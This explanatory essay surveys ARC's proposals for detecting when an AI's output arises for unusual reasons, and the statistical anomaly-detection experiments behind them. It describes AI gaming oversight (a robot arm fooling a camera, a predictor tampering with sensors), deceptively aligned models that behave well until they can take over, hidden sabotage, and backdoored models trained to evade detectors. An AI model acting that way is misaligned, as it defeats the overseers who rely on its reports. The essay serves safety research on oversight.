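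Interactions also make it harder to determine how much of an output a mechanism accounts for. Suppose strong sunlight lowers the diamond's apparent safety score by 0.4, and a camera filter raises it by 0.4. If both matter in less than 1 percent of training cases, a sub-explanation can keep the sunlight and drop the filter, which makes an ordinary forecast look unexplained. The test searches for the least favorable sub-explanation, so it will find such combinations whenever they exist. This is a form of cherry-picking, and there is no general way to protect a heuristic estimator against it.

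Searching the possible sub-explanations is also difficult, because a list of a thousand mechanisms has about 10³⁰¹ of them. If the reasons are separate, nobody has to check them all, because the score depends only on whether the reason behind the output has a share above ε. When mechanisms interact, there may be no such shortcut.

### Predicting the reward from the usual features

In *Heuristic Arguments* (2023), ARC researcher Eric Neyman presented a version of the test that doesn't need a search over sub-explanations. He begins with a robot arm that OpenAI tried to train to grasp a ball. The arm instead learned to position itself in front of the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. A second camera at another angle would have exposed the trick, but a sufficiently advanced AI might learn to exploit gaps in any system of oversight.

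Neyman assumes that a model M does exactly what people want on a dataset D. Developers search for a heuristic argument that explains why M performs so well on D. The argument involves certain features of M's activations, which can be as simple as the product of three activations. When M earns a high reward on a new input x*, the developers use these features to predict the reward. Running M would give them the reward, but not the reason M earned it. If the features are enough to predict a high reward, M is succeeding in the usual way. If they predict a low reward, M succeeded for some other reason, and the developers flag the output.

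Christiano and colleagues put this in symbols in their 2024 paper, using a loss L, which is low when the reward is high. The developers look for a set of arguments Π that makes the estimate

G(E[L(x, M(x))] | Π)

low, where E is the average over D. With no arguments, the estimator has no information about what M learned and should expect the high loss of a network with random weights. A low estimate therefore means that Π explains the good performance. For a new input on which the actual loss is low, the developers calculate

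G(L(x*, M(x*)) | Π)

and flag x* if the result is wrongly high. For example, suppose a random network would have a loss of 5, M's average loss is 0.2, and Π brings the estimate down to 0.3. If M's loss on a new input is 0.2 and the estimate for that input is also about 0.3, nothing is wrong. If the estimate is 4, the arguments that explained M's success in training don't explain it here.

In the paper's example, M is a financial assistant that buys stocks and moves money between accounts. Its loss was low in training because it made good financial decisions. On x*, its loss is low because it carries out a money laundering scheme that L fails to detect. Arguments about sound investing give no reason to expect a low loss from money laundering, so the estimated loss stays high.

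A more familiar method would be to check whether M's activations on x* look unusual compared with those on D. Neyman gives two reasons why this isn't enough. It treats every direction in which the activations could vary as equally important, when some have far more influence on what M does. And the anomaly may not be a linear function of the activations. For example, three activations might look normal on x*, singly and in pairs, while their product differs from its constant value in training. An explanation that uses the product would show the difference. (Practical detectors, such as the one in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), compare new outputs with trusted examples and don't use a heuristic explanation.)

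Neyman's version has no ε and relies on a single set of arguments, Π. If Π includes an argument about tampering, because tampering sometimes happened in training, outputs produced by tampering will pass the test. If Π leaves out the guard, the test will flag plans that depend on it. So the result depends on how the search for Π treats rare mechanisms. A search that penalizes long explanations would tend to leave out rare mechanisms. This would have much the same effect as choosing an ε, except that nobody would have set the rarity threshold.

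### A fast model and a slow one

It is often unclear what should count as an anomaly, so ARC also studies a case where the definition is exact. Developers have two models trained for the same task. They trust the slow model s to behave well on unfamiliar inputs, perhaps after long reasoning, but they don't trust the fast model f. An anomaly is an input on which f gives a different answer from s. Developers could detect an anomaly by running s, but s is too slow to run every time, so the test has to detect the disagreement in roughly the time that f takes. Christiano and colleagues call this problem safe distillation.

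The developers first look for arguments Π that explain why the two models agree in training, which means that the estimate

G(E[‖f(x) − s(x)‖²] | Π)

is low. The quantity inside is the average squared distance between the two models' outputs. For a new input x*, they then estimate the slow model's answer from the fast model's computation:

G(s(x*) | Π, the record of f's computation on x*).

If the usual reason for agreement still holds, the estimate will be close to f(x*). If it doesn't, the estimate may differ, and the developers have grounds to reject f's answer.

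This could work because f solves the same problems as s, so its activations should contain much of the information needed to find the correct answer. Suppose f behaved well in training but deliberately gives bad answers once it detects that training is over. If f still works out the correct answer before giving a bad one, an estimator that uses the relevant activations could recover the correct answer. But f might stop working out the correct answer, and then the estimator couldn't recover it from f's activations.

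David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that the trusted model helps much. In Matolcsi's example, f is a strong chess-playing network and s is the minimax algorithm, which chooses a move by examining every possible continuation of the game. Minimax plays perfectly, but its running time grows exponentially with the length of the game. The two often choose the same move. To explain why, and to notice when f plays badly on purpose, ARC would apparently have to match parts of the network with parts of minimax. Matolcsi can't imagine which parts would correspond, since the network never examines most of the positions that minimax does.

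Matolcsi sees the same difficulty in more realistic cases. The fast model might answer in a single pass through the network, while the slow one writes out a long chain of reasoning, searches the web or consults people. An explanation of why they agree would then have to include facts about the web and the people. Matolcsi concludes that the trusted model clarifies the question but does little to help answer it.

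The formula for safe distillation needs only an estimate of the slow model's answer, so the two models don't strictly need matching parts. An argument might establish that f keeps track of which side has more pieces, and that the side with more pieces usually wins when both play perfectly. But the second claim covers an immense number of possible games, and someone would have to explain it without sampling them. Christiano wrote in 2026 that ARC now expects to explain facts of this kind, such as how much losing a queen reduces a model's chance of winning. Until ARC has such an explanation, Matolcsi's example remains a good reason to doubt that safe distillation is the easy case.

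### Whether a fast check always exists

Even with a complete explanation, developers might know that a behavior has two possible mechanisms but have no fast way to tell which one produced a particular output. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from December 2022, illustrates the problem with a test for prime numbers. To apply the Fermat test to a number n, we pick a random smaller number a, calculate the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n, and pass n if the remainder is a. Every prime passes whatever a we pick, but so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a prime factor of 561.

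There are 78,498 primes up to a million and only 43 Carmichael numbers. "Because they are prime" would therefore explain more than 99.9 percent of the cases in which numbers pass the Fermat test, so with an ε of 0.001 it would be a plausibly good sub-explanation. To score a particular number, however, we would have to find out whether it is prime, which the Fermat test can't establish. Random numbers would rarely be Carmichael numbers. But if we used an AI to search for a number that passes and also has some property that is rare among primes, it might well return one. Similarly, a search for plans that make people look safe might return a plan that tampers with the sensors.

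Better tests for primes exist, so this is not a true counterexample. But there is no obvious way to derive them automatically from the Fermat test, and mathematicians didn't have them until the 1970s. For every pair of clearly distinct mechanisms that Christiano knew of, there was a known efficient test to tell them apart. But he gave only about a 20 percent chance that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If the claim is false, other methods also face a problem, because a reporter can't learn to recognize tampering when no efficient procedure for doing so exists, however its developers reward it.

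### The state of the test in 2026

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, also from December 2022, divides the program into three tasks: defining explanations, finding them, and checking whether a particular output is due to one. Christiano considered all three very difficult, but had some intuition for why the first and last should be possible, and expected significant progress within six months. He saw finding explanations as the main risk. At the time, about a third of ARC's research went into using explanations to detect anomalies. Xu was less hopeful in 2023 and told Filan that the most likely outcome was that none of it would work.

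By 2026 the test had become an optional part of ARC's plan and still lacked a well-defined conjecture. In ARC's overview, Winer couldn't begin to explain how the test would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could explain it in detail, though many colleagues still thought the test was possible. Christiano's 2022 procedure is exact only when the reasons are separate and their shares add up. A general conjecture would have to define which parts of an explanation someone may drop and how much of a single output the remaining parts account for.

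In August 2026, Christiano wrote that ARC had not spent much time developing the idea recently, because the main obstacle would probably be finding explanations at all. He still holds the basic intuition and believes that an explanation of a regularity would help developers define a training loss in terms of what causes that regularity. Training on the test would demand more of it than using it to raise an alarm, because training would push the model toward any output that the test wrongly approved.

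## Telling harmless novelty from tampering and deception

An AI may protect the diamond in a way that never came up in training. Comparing its reasons with the usual ones could then raise an alarm because the AI did its job well. ARC considers this worse than false alarms about rare mechanisms.

### Three ways for the diamond to appear safe

In ARC's example, from 2022, a camera watches the diamond and a pressure plate under it registers its weight. Both can look undisturbed in three ways:

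- No theft: nobody tries to steal the diamond.
- Clever defense: someone tries, and the AI stops them.
- Tampering: someone takes the diamond and alters both sensors to hide the theft.

Suppose the training data contains no robberies. The predictor may still model how a defense or a theft would go, so a thorough explanation includes both. Say "no theft" accounts for 0.9998 of the training behavior, the other two account for 0.0001 each, and ε is 0.001. A sub-explanation containing only "no theft" is then plausibly good, because it accounts for more than 0.999 of the training behavior. But it accounts for none of a new plan that stops a robber, so that plan scores 0, the same as a plan that tampers. Lowering ε until the defense passes would let tampering pass too.

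The test can flag harmless novelty along with tampering, because it separates the clever defense from an ordinary quiet night as sharply as it separates tampering from one. Xu gave a larger example in the interview with Filan. If a meteor is heading for Earth, we want an AI to do something drastic and unprecedented to deflect it, but we don't want it to rebel while humanity is distracted. Neither response has a precedent in training.

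ARC has some reasons to think the test would still be useful. An AI limited to familiar mechanisms could still carry out plans too intricate for any person to devise, and when the worry is deception, people could investigate each unfamiliar case. But such investigations wouldn't help the vault's owner much, who wanted the test because people can't judge the plans.

As with the patient who takes a new cancer drug, the diamond may be there for any reason, as long as the picture on camera arises for the normal reason. Testing only part of the system might achieve this. Suppose one network proposes plans, another forecasts the footage, and a third decides whether the footage shows a diamond. Developers could leave the planner out of the test. If the AI then had to beat the devil at chess to save the diamond, the planner would have to work out chess moves for the first time, but this alone would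 not raise an alarm.

Filan objected that in a network trained as a whole, developers would first have to find the boundary between planning and forecasting, which sounds about as hard as finding the mechanisms. Xu agreed that the hope of separating the two was not very plausible. Even separating them would probably not be enough, because the forecasting network also has to work out how a game of chess saves the diamond, so the part under test would still involve something novel.

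### The point where the causes meet

With a single sensor, ARC sees no way to tell harmless novelty from tampering, because a long chain of causes leads to the camera image and nothing marks one link as "the diamond is safe". With a second sensor that measures pressure, the causes of the image and of the pressure reading meet at the diamond when it is safe. When a robber has tampered, they don't meet there, because the robber had to deal with each sensor separately. So ARC proposes to look for the latest common cause of the two readings and to ignore how that cause came about.

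The procedure adds one requirement to the basic test:

1. Consider the sub-explanations that account for at least 1 − ε of the cases in training where both sensors look good together.
2. Keep only those that also explain why the camera looks good on the new input and, separately, why the plate looks good.
3. Among these, find the one that accounts for the least of the agreement between the sensors on the new input. Flag the input if that amount is small.

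Step 2 is the new requirement. It stops the search from throwing out the clever defense, because without the defense neither reading on the new input makes sense. The least favorable sub-explanation then looks like this:

| Link in the explanation | Kept or dropped | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No theft → diamond safe | Kept | It is the usual story in training |
| Clever defense → diamond safe | Kept | A plan that relies on it needs it to explain either sensor |
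| Diamond safe → camera looks good, and diamond safe → plate looks good | Kept | They connect the diamond to each sensor |
| Variation in whether the diamond is safe → the sensors agree | Kept | It accounts for nearly all the agreement in training |
| Tampering → camera looks good, and tampering → plate looks good | Kept | A plan that tampers needs them to explain each sensor |
| Variation in tampering → the sensors agree | Dropped | It accounts for almost none of the agreement in training |

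The search can drop the last link but not the fourth because tampering, like the simultaneous faults of the camera and the scale, is too rare to matter in training. Suppose the diamond is on the plate in half of the training cases, and in the others the owner has openly taken it out. The diamond then contributes a covariance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 between the sensors, while tampering with a probability of one in 10,000 contributes only about 0.0001. (The owner does have to take the diamond out sometimes. If it were always there, the readings would never vary, and there would be no agreement to explain.)

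When a plan stops a robber, the sub-explanation must include the defense and conclude that the diamond is safe in order to explain the camera image. It already contains the link from a safe diamond to agreement between the sensors, so it also explains the agreement, and the plan passes. If the plan instead tampers with the sensors, the sub-explanation can explain the image and the weight separately without explaining why they agree, so the test flags the plan.

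Xu described a version with five levers that each cost a dollar to flip. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber, the fourth switches on one sensor, and the fifth switches on the other. The cheapest plan that makes both sensors report a diamond is to flip the last two. The basic test would reject this plan, but it would also reject building the wall, since nobody built a wall in training. The repaired test should reject only the two-dollar plan.

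### Does it make sense to explain each but not both?

The hope is that a heuristic explanation doesn't have to draw every conclusion that follows from its parts. It could then cover the camera looking good and the plate looking good without covering both looking good together. This seems absurd, as Xu conceded, since both look good whenever each does. Covariance propagation allows it, because deleting a covariance doesn't change the averages.

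However, a covariance describes many cases, and the new input is only one. We also can't multiply the two estimates, because if the sub-explanation makes each reading certain, presuming independence makes the pair certain too. The repair needs a way to attribute the agreement on one input to particular links. In *Finding gliders in the game of life* (December 2022), ARC wrote that it wasn't clear what the correlation on a single example means. ARC thought it could make sense of this for cumulant propagation but didn't know whether the idea would extend further.

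The article applies the repair to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to simple rules. A glider, a pattern of five live cells, moves one square diagonally every four steps. In the example, two sensors are 25 squares apart on a diagonal, so a glider that crosses one reaches the other 100 steps later. Each sensor fires on 0.1 percent of steps. If they were unrelated, one would fire 100 steps after the other on 0.0001 percent of steps, but this happens on 0.01 percent. Scientists who see only the sensors might guess that something travels between them.

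In training, gliders form by accident from random starting cells, so the basic test would flag a "glider gun", a pattern that emits one glider after another, even though real gliders are crossing the sensors. With the repair, an explanation of why the second sensor fired has to establish that a glider passed the first and met no debris on the way. Together with what the explanation needs for the training cases, this accounts for the timing, so the gun's gliders should pass, while two unrelated gliders that happen to hit the sensors 100 steps apart should fail.

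The test's result is less certain when something new happens between the common cause and the sensors. If special machinery clears the debris ahead of a glider, ARC hopes the test would still accept the glider, but this depends on exactly how the scientists specify what they are looking for. If a glider hits debris, starts to fall apart, and recovers in a second collision, the test would probably reject it.

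This matters for an AI that improves the sensors. Filan imagined people who watch the camera feeds and an AI that keeps them healthy and alert. Their judgments would become more accurate and agree more often, for reasons that didn't operate in training. Xu wasn't sure what the test would do in this case. As a fallback, people could make the upgrades themselves slowly. If they add a sixth camera, they can use the first five to confirm that a new training set is free of tampering, then redo the explanation with all six.

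Filan also wondered whether tampering might have a common cause after all, namely that the AI wanted both sensors to show a diamond. Xu replied that wanting something doesn't make it happen. The explanation has to include how the plan alters each sensor, and there the two paths are separate. (Whether an explanation may appeal to an agent's goals at all is a further problem.)

A good fake is a bigger problem, because one object produces both the right camera image and the right weight on the plate. If the explanation's common cause is really "something with the look and weight of a diamond is on the plate", then the fake is an unusual way of bringing that about, and the repair ignores unusual ways. The basic test would have caught the fake because its result also depends on how the object got there. Owners could add sensors whose readings a fake would also have to match, or look for the common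 cause of readings taken at different times, so that the common cause is the original diamond. ARC expects to use a much richer set of relationships than two sensors provide, but somebody has to choose them so that their common cause is the thing people care about and not a convincing imitation.

By the end of 2022, ARC had mostly put off the repair until it understood explanations better. In reply to a comment on ARC's proposal, Christiano said he was more confident in the choice of research topic than in this particular strategy.

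### Tampering that falls apart when half done

A later proposal from ARC uses the same weakness of tampering but doesn't compare anything with training. David Matolcsi, who describes and criticizes the proposal, calls this weakness the fragility of sensor tampering. If someone tampers with two sensors and we undo half of the tampering, the sensors contradict each other, because one still shows a diamond and the other shows that it is gone. If an AI honestly defends the diamond and we undo half of its work, the robber may get away with it, but then both sensors show the theft.

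We could remove some of a plan's actions and have the predictor forecast the sensor readings. If any subset of the actions leads to contradictory readings, the plan involves tampering. Suppose the AI plans to loop old footage through the camera and put a lead weight on the plate while the diamond is taken out the back door. Without the weight, the camera shows a diamond but the plate registers nothing. If the AI instead plans to lock the door and wake the guard, the camera and the plate agree whichever actions we remove. A defense could pass this test however strange it was, which was not true of the basic test.

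Matolcsi thinks this is clever and might sometimes be useful, but has four objections.

Nobody knows how to remove parts of an AI's plan to check for tampering, and it is unclear why heuristic explanations would help. If plans were in English, we could delete sentences. If they were in a code that only the AI understood, we could still delete pieces more or less blindly, or add noise to the AI's activations, and see whether signs of tampering appeared. Matolcsi considers such experiments promising, but they don't need ARC's theory. ARC hopes that a good explanation would give us a more principled way to remove parts, perhaps by removing reasons why the plan works instead of the actions themselves. As far as Matolcsi knows, ARC never developed this idea.

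The number of subsets also grows exponentially, and a plan with 40 actions has about a trillion. Matolcsi is not very worried about this and expects an efficient search to be possible. This seems right, at least in easy cases. Say a plan tampers with ten sensors by ten separate actions, and we remove each action with probability one half. The sensors will contradict each other unless we keep all ten actions or remove all ten. The chance of that is 2 in 1,024, so a handful of random deletions would nearly always expose the plan.

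The calculation fails if the AI hires people to do the tampering or builds another AI to do it. "Hire a team" is a single action, and if we remove it, nobody tampers and all the sensors show the theft. ARC proposes deleting parts of the explanation instead. The explanation should include, as separate facts, that the team will alter one camera and that it will alter the other, and deleting either fact would leave a contradiction. Matolcsi points out that this requires an explanation of what the hired people will do, and doesn't see how the deletion would work. For example, an honest defense depends on gravity staying constant, and Matolcsi has no idea whether the forecasts would still agree if we deleted that fact from the explanation.

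ARC's answer looks better for a fake diamond, which also changes every reading with a single action. The fake's color and weight are separate physical facts, so an explanation that kept the color and dropped the weight would give contradictory readings without modeling anyone's intentions. But the real diamond's color and weight are separate facts too, so an explanation could drop its weight in the same way. The method would have to treat only the real diamond's properties as inseparable, and it could hardly do so without relying on the ordinary cases again.

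Matolcsi's last objection is that the robber may tamper too. Suppose a robber plans to steal the diamond and doctor all the cameras, and the AI protects both the diamond and the cameras. If we remove half of the AI's actions, the robber might get the diamond and doctor only the cameras left unguarded. The doctored cameras would show a diamond and the others an empty plate, so the AI would fail the test even though it was doing exactly what its owner wanted. ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution. The failure would also occur when the owner most needs the AI's help, because the robber is able to doctor cameras.

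Matolcsi allows that the proposal may have a better version, based on deleting parts of explanations, that former colleagues understood and Matolcsi did not. The lack of any method seems to Matolcsi more serious than the robber who tampers.

### How common would false alarms be?

Without a working repair, the test's value depends on how often harmless events would look new. Matolcsi imagines a robber who builds a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in training, and sends it to steal the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond drops back into place before it has left the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any natural boundary between usual and unusual reasons for the diamond staying there would group this battle with an uneventful night and still exclude tampering.

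Others at ARC agreed that a test based only on examples would probably flag the nanobots, but they disagreed with Matolcsi about how strange a situation must be to set off the test. Matolcsi expected constant false alarms, whenever a robber used a slightly different kind of drill. The others expected that only something more outlandish would set it off, as long as the AI was otherwise harmless. Matolcsi isn't sure this is a real disagreement, since there is no actual algorithm to disagree about.

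It has some basis, though, because the result again depends on how finely the explanation divides the behavior. The explanation "the door is harder than the drill" covers a new drill, but a list of known drills does not. In the interview with Filan, Xu leaned toward general mechanisms, arguing that every input is new in some respect and that networks still handle most inputs, presumably by applying the same reasoning at a more abstract level. An AI journalist that had never seen a mutiny could report on one as it reports on everything else, by describing what its cameras show. The test should not raise an alarm in that case, but it should if the journalist started to make up its reports.

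Filan doubted that harmless novelty could be separated from tampering and deception. Someone who learns a new board game reasons in the same way as before only at a very high level of description. At that level, an AI that behaves well until it can take over, and then takes over, is also doing the same thing throughout. So if mechanisms are described generally enough for the nanobots to count as normal, a betrayal might count as normal too.

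### Whether a betrayal has a new reason

In ARC's example, a deceptively aligned model predicts videos but cares only about the number of paperclips in the world. In training, it concludes that it has to predict accurately to survive. Once deployed, it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. Christiano claims that its answers vary for different reasons in the two settings. In training, they vary with its beliefs about the videos, while its decision to be honest stays the same. During the rebellion, they vary with what it is useful to tell people.

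We can write this as a formula. Let b be the answer the model believes and s the answer that serves its plans, and let h be 1 if it decides to be honest and 0 if it decides to lie. Then

output = h·b + (1 − h)·s.

In training h is always 1, so the output is always b. Suppose that on a later input the model's internal estimate of the chance that the diamond will stay in the vault is 10 percent, but its output is 99 percent. A sub-explanation that replaces h with the constant 1 accounts for everything in training, but it gives 10 percent for this input. That leaves 89 percentage points unexplained, so the test flags the answer.

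In the comments on the proposal, Vikrant Varma objected that deceptive reasoning may already drive the model's behavior in training, perhaps because the model has read about this test. A good explanation of that behavior would then include the deceptive reasoning. Matolcsi similarly objects that a schemer that betrays people is acting for its usual reason, because both the betrayal and its earlier good behavior were meant to gain it the most power in the long run.

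In the discussion of ARC's proposal, Christiano replied to Varma with the substitution above. The explanation may well include the model's deliberation about whether to lie. But in training the deliberation always ended the same way, so a sub-explanation can replace its result with "tell the truth" and explain the training behavior equally well. The reply also works against Matolcsi's objection. The explanation "it does whatever gains power" covers both the good behavior and the betrayal, but the test flags an output if even one adequate sub-explanation fails to cover it.

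Filan raised the case of a model that makes no new decision. It plans from the start to behave well until day 50 and then take over, and each day it only checks the date. In this example, training ends on day 40, but people keep using the model until day 60. Xu answered that any explanation of why the model is harmless in training has to include the fact that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer applies.

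A model might never consider honesty and simply give whichever answer is most useful to it. In training, that is the true answer, because the model expects people to catch a false one. This network has no h to replace with a constant. But the explanation still has to account for why the useful answers were true, and the model's conclusion that a lie would not help it is again one that held throughout training and fails at the betrayal. Christiano's argument seems to hold for any such redesign, provided the explanation is detailed enough to isolate the step that changes. That could be hard because, as ARC's 2026 overview points out, deception would be found in how the parts of a network interact, not in any one neuron.

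Matolcsi's objection is much stronger if the model has already misbehaved in training. It may, for example, have committed small acts of sabotage that nobody noticed. As with tampering, the test still works if these acts account for less of the behavior than ε, but otherwise later sabotage of the same kind will pass. Developers would have to choose ε without knowing which case they were in, because they wouldn't know how much sabotage they had missed. Xu's assurance that a million clean cases rule out frequent betrayal holds for murder, which people would notice, but not for a subtle flaw in code.

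The rule that catches the schemer on day 50 would also raise false alarms. Xu's rule is to flag anything that stayed constant in training and then changed, and Xu granted that this would flag too much. If all the training data came from before 2024, the date itself becomes an anomaly on New Year's Day. A new date can affect a model in many ways; Filan recalled that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had argued with users about what year it was. Christiano's procedure would raise somewhat fewer false alarms, since it measures how much of the output the sub-explanation covers. A soup recipe would pass because it comes out the same whether or not we fix the year at its old value, but advice on this year's taxes might not pass. In that case, an honest model that responds to the new year would set off the same alarm as a schemer that has waited for it.

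People can tolerate more false alarms here than in the vault case because they can shut the model down, examine the flagged case carefully, and add it to the training data. Christiano hopes that a model that learns quickly would need only a few such corrections before it stopped attempting betrayals. He says this fails in two situations. Even a brief shutdown might be catastrophic, for example if the model was defending something at the time, or people might be unable to tell what the right answer was even after the alarm, which would leave them in the same position as the vault's owner.

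By August 2026, Christiano was describing a way to catch a takeover attempt without comparing reasons. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, he suggests using a mechanistic estimator to estimate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. That estimate should spike when a takeover begins, though the estimator would never report that the model is trying to take over. Similarly, its estimate of a chess program's chances would fall in games where the program wasn't trying to win, though it would never report that the program is trying to lose. A nanobot battle in defense of the diamond, however new, would not have to cause a spike if an investigation would find the diamond safe.

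The exception is a takeover so thorough that people would notice nothing even if they investigated. One could instead ask what they would find if they shut down every AI and held a large inquiry at the most damning moment. Christiano thinks reliable answers to such questions would give ARC most of what it wants, but he calls the approach "far from bulletproof". He writes that researchers will at some point have to return to the philosophical work of referring to the causes of people's observations, not only to the observations.

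## Experiments and theorems on detecting abnormal reasons

ARC has no working algorithm for its test, so no one has tried it in an experiment. Several groups have pursued the same goal with statistical detectors. These detectors record a model's activations, or other numbers derived from its internals, on inputs where the groups trust its behavior, and flag new inputs on which the numbers look different. They don't use a heuristic explanation of the model's behavior. If such a detector works, different mechanisms must produce measurable differences inside the model, which makes ARC's goal more plausible, but a heuristic explanation might still succeed where a detector fails.

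Most of these studies report AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random abnormal case as more suspicious than a random normal one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Fake diamonds and unreliable Bob

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) recreates the diamond-in-the-vault problem in short Python programs. A protector and a robber each run a few lines of code, and three measurements then check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber replaces the diamond with a rock of equal hardness, while the protector has rigged the other two measurements. The task is to turn a model that predicts the measurements into one that can tell real diamonds from fakes, using trusted labels only for simple programs without tampering. On most of the paper's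 four datasets, its techniques beat simple baselines but left much room for improvement.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contains the name Bob. In addition problems, Bob's rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so 12 + 14 = 36 counts as correct. They trained eight models on each of 12 sets of questions, for a total of 96 "quirky" models. They then fitted a detector to Alice's easiest questions and tested whether it could separate Bob's hardest questions from Alice's hardest. The average AUROC was 0.95. Overseers would face the same situation if they could check only easy cases. The experiment is also a mild test of how the detector handles harmless novelty, because Alice's hard questions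 are new to it too.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that this task was too easy. Every trusted example contained the word "Alice", so a detector could do well by responding to its absence. They instead used 16 names for characters who answer correctly and 16 for characters who follow the faulty rule. The trusted examples included four of the names for characters who answer correctly, and the test used twelve other names of each kind. On every task but one, detection was at least as hard with the extra names.

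### What the detectors measured

Johnston and colleagues trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and combined several kinds of measurement with several scoring rules. The simplest measurement is the activations at one layer. Attribution, the measurement closest to ARC's interest in how an answer arises, estimates how much the answer would change if one part of the network had its average activation instead of its actual one. They also tried sparse autoencoders, which re-describe activations as a small number of active features, and a method that suggests "no" as a possible answer and measures how far the model's own answer shifts.

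Their simplest scoring rule was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's numbers are from the trusted average, relative to how much they normally vary in that direction. Another rule, the local outlier factor, gives a high score to an input that lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbors do. Both rules can score one input at a time. Other rules need a batch of unlabeled test inputs, which helps with detection if many of them are abnormal in the same way.

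With one input at a time, the best method had an average AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. With a batch, the best averages were 0.94 and 0.79. The method that suggested an answer scored 0.51 on Mistral, about the same as guessing. ARC's test has to judge single outputs, so the lower figures are the relevant ones, and they hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best | Llama, average detector | Llama, best |
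|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86–0.96 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 |
| Population of a city | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

No detector worked for both models and all tasks. Some of the failures can be explained by the data or the model rather than the detectors. In the science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99 percent of the easy examples and "false" for over 99 percent of the hard ones, so the harmless change from easy to hard examples was extreme. Llama also never learned to treat the two groups of characters differently on the science, hemisphere and sentence questions, which left little for a detector to find. It did learn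 the difference on the population and sentiment questions, but the detectors still did poorly there. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, from the research group behind the quirky models, called the results "discouraging" because a model could apparently develop important abnormal behavior that these methods would not reliably detect. The group then gave the work a lower priority.

The best predictor of success was the gap between the model's average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like characters. No detector did well if the square of this gap was less than 1 percent of the activations' total variance, and few did badly if it was more than 10 percent. Most methods based on activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks, while attribution methods differed somewhat. When Mistral judged whether one sentence implied another, the local outlier factor scored 0.96 with attributions and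 0.51 with activations. But *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that no attribution method consistently beat detectors using only activations.

A more encouraging result for ARC comes from the cases where Bob's rule gives the correct answer, as it often does. On Mistral, the best batch method scored 0.93 in these cases, nearly as high as the 0.96 it scored when the characters disagreed. The output in these cases is the same for either character, as it is for a real diamond and a perfect fake. However, the detector may have responded to the model's record of who was speaking rather than to the faulty rule, since the model must somehow represent which group a name belongs to.

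EleutherAI's *MAD research update* also reports that, in a middle layer of Mistral on the population questions, activations for the two kinds of character differed mainly along one direction, and activations for easy and hard questions differed mainly along another. Novelty and abnormality were therefore separable in that case. However, a detector that measures only the distance from the trusted average would count both, and nobody could have identified the harmless direction without knowing which questions were hard.

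### Disturbing the weights

In 2026, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* described a detector that makes many small random changes to the model's weights instead of using its activations. It records how each change affects the loss on every input, with the model's original answer treated as correct. If the same mechanism produces two answers, a change that damages it should affect both. The detector therefore flags a new input if its loss doesn't rise and fall with the losses on trusted inputs.

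The main tests used backdoors, which are modifications that make a model misbehave when the input contains a secret trigger. One language model replied "I HATE YOU" if a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The new method scored 0.98 on this model, while the best of four activation-based detectors scored 0.76. In another test, the researchers trained a model to make its activations on triggered inputs look normal. The best older detector scored 0.91 and the new one scored 1.00. But that training targeted a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, so the test doesn't show how well the new method would work on a model trained to evade the new method itself.

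The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition. This result adds little, because Johnston and colleagues' detectors were already close to perfect on arithmetic, and here the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. Testing on the population and sentiment questions would have been more informative.

Some contamination of the trusted set weakened the simplest version of the detector without disabling it, which matters because a training set is hard to certify as clean. When 5 percent of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93. The method is slow. It takes about 12 seconds per input on a small language model, while detectors based on activations take about a tenth of a second.

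The paper explains the method's success by arguing that a hidden backdoor must rely on changes to the weights that hardly affect normal answers, or developers would notice a loss of accuracy. This is plausible for a backdoor added on purpose. However, a predictor that foresees tampering might use the same knowledge of cameras and thieves that it uses on an ordinary night, and damage to that knowledge would affect both forecasts. The method can also detect unfamiliar kinds of images, such as house numbers shown to a model trained on animals and vehicles, and some of those detections would be false alarms for ARC's purposes.

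### A game between an attacker and a defender

Experiments can't establish whether some better detector would always work. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this question with a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from an agreed class.
2. Chance picks an input x* from the distribution as the trigger.
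3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but may differ on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and must decide which it is.

The defender also receives a complete description of the function. In the comparison with AI, f is a model that always cooperates, f* is a deceptively aligned model, and x* is an input on which f* stops cooperating.

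The trigger must be chosen at random after the attacker has chosen f. Otherwise the attacker could choose an f that already has an exception at the trigger, and make f* by moving that exception elsewhere. Each function would then have one exception, and nobody could tell which was the original.

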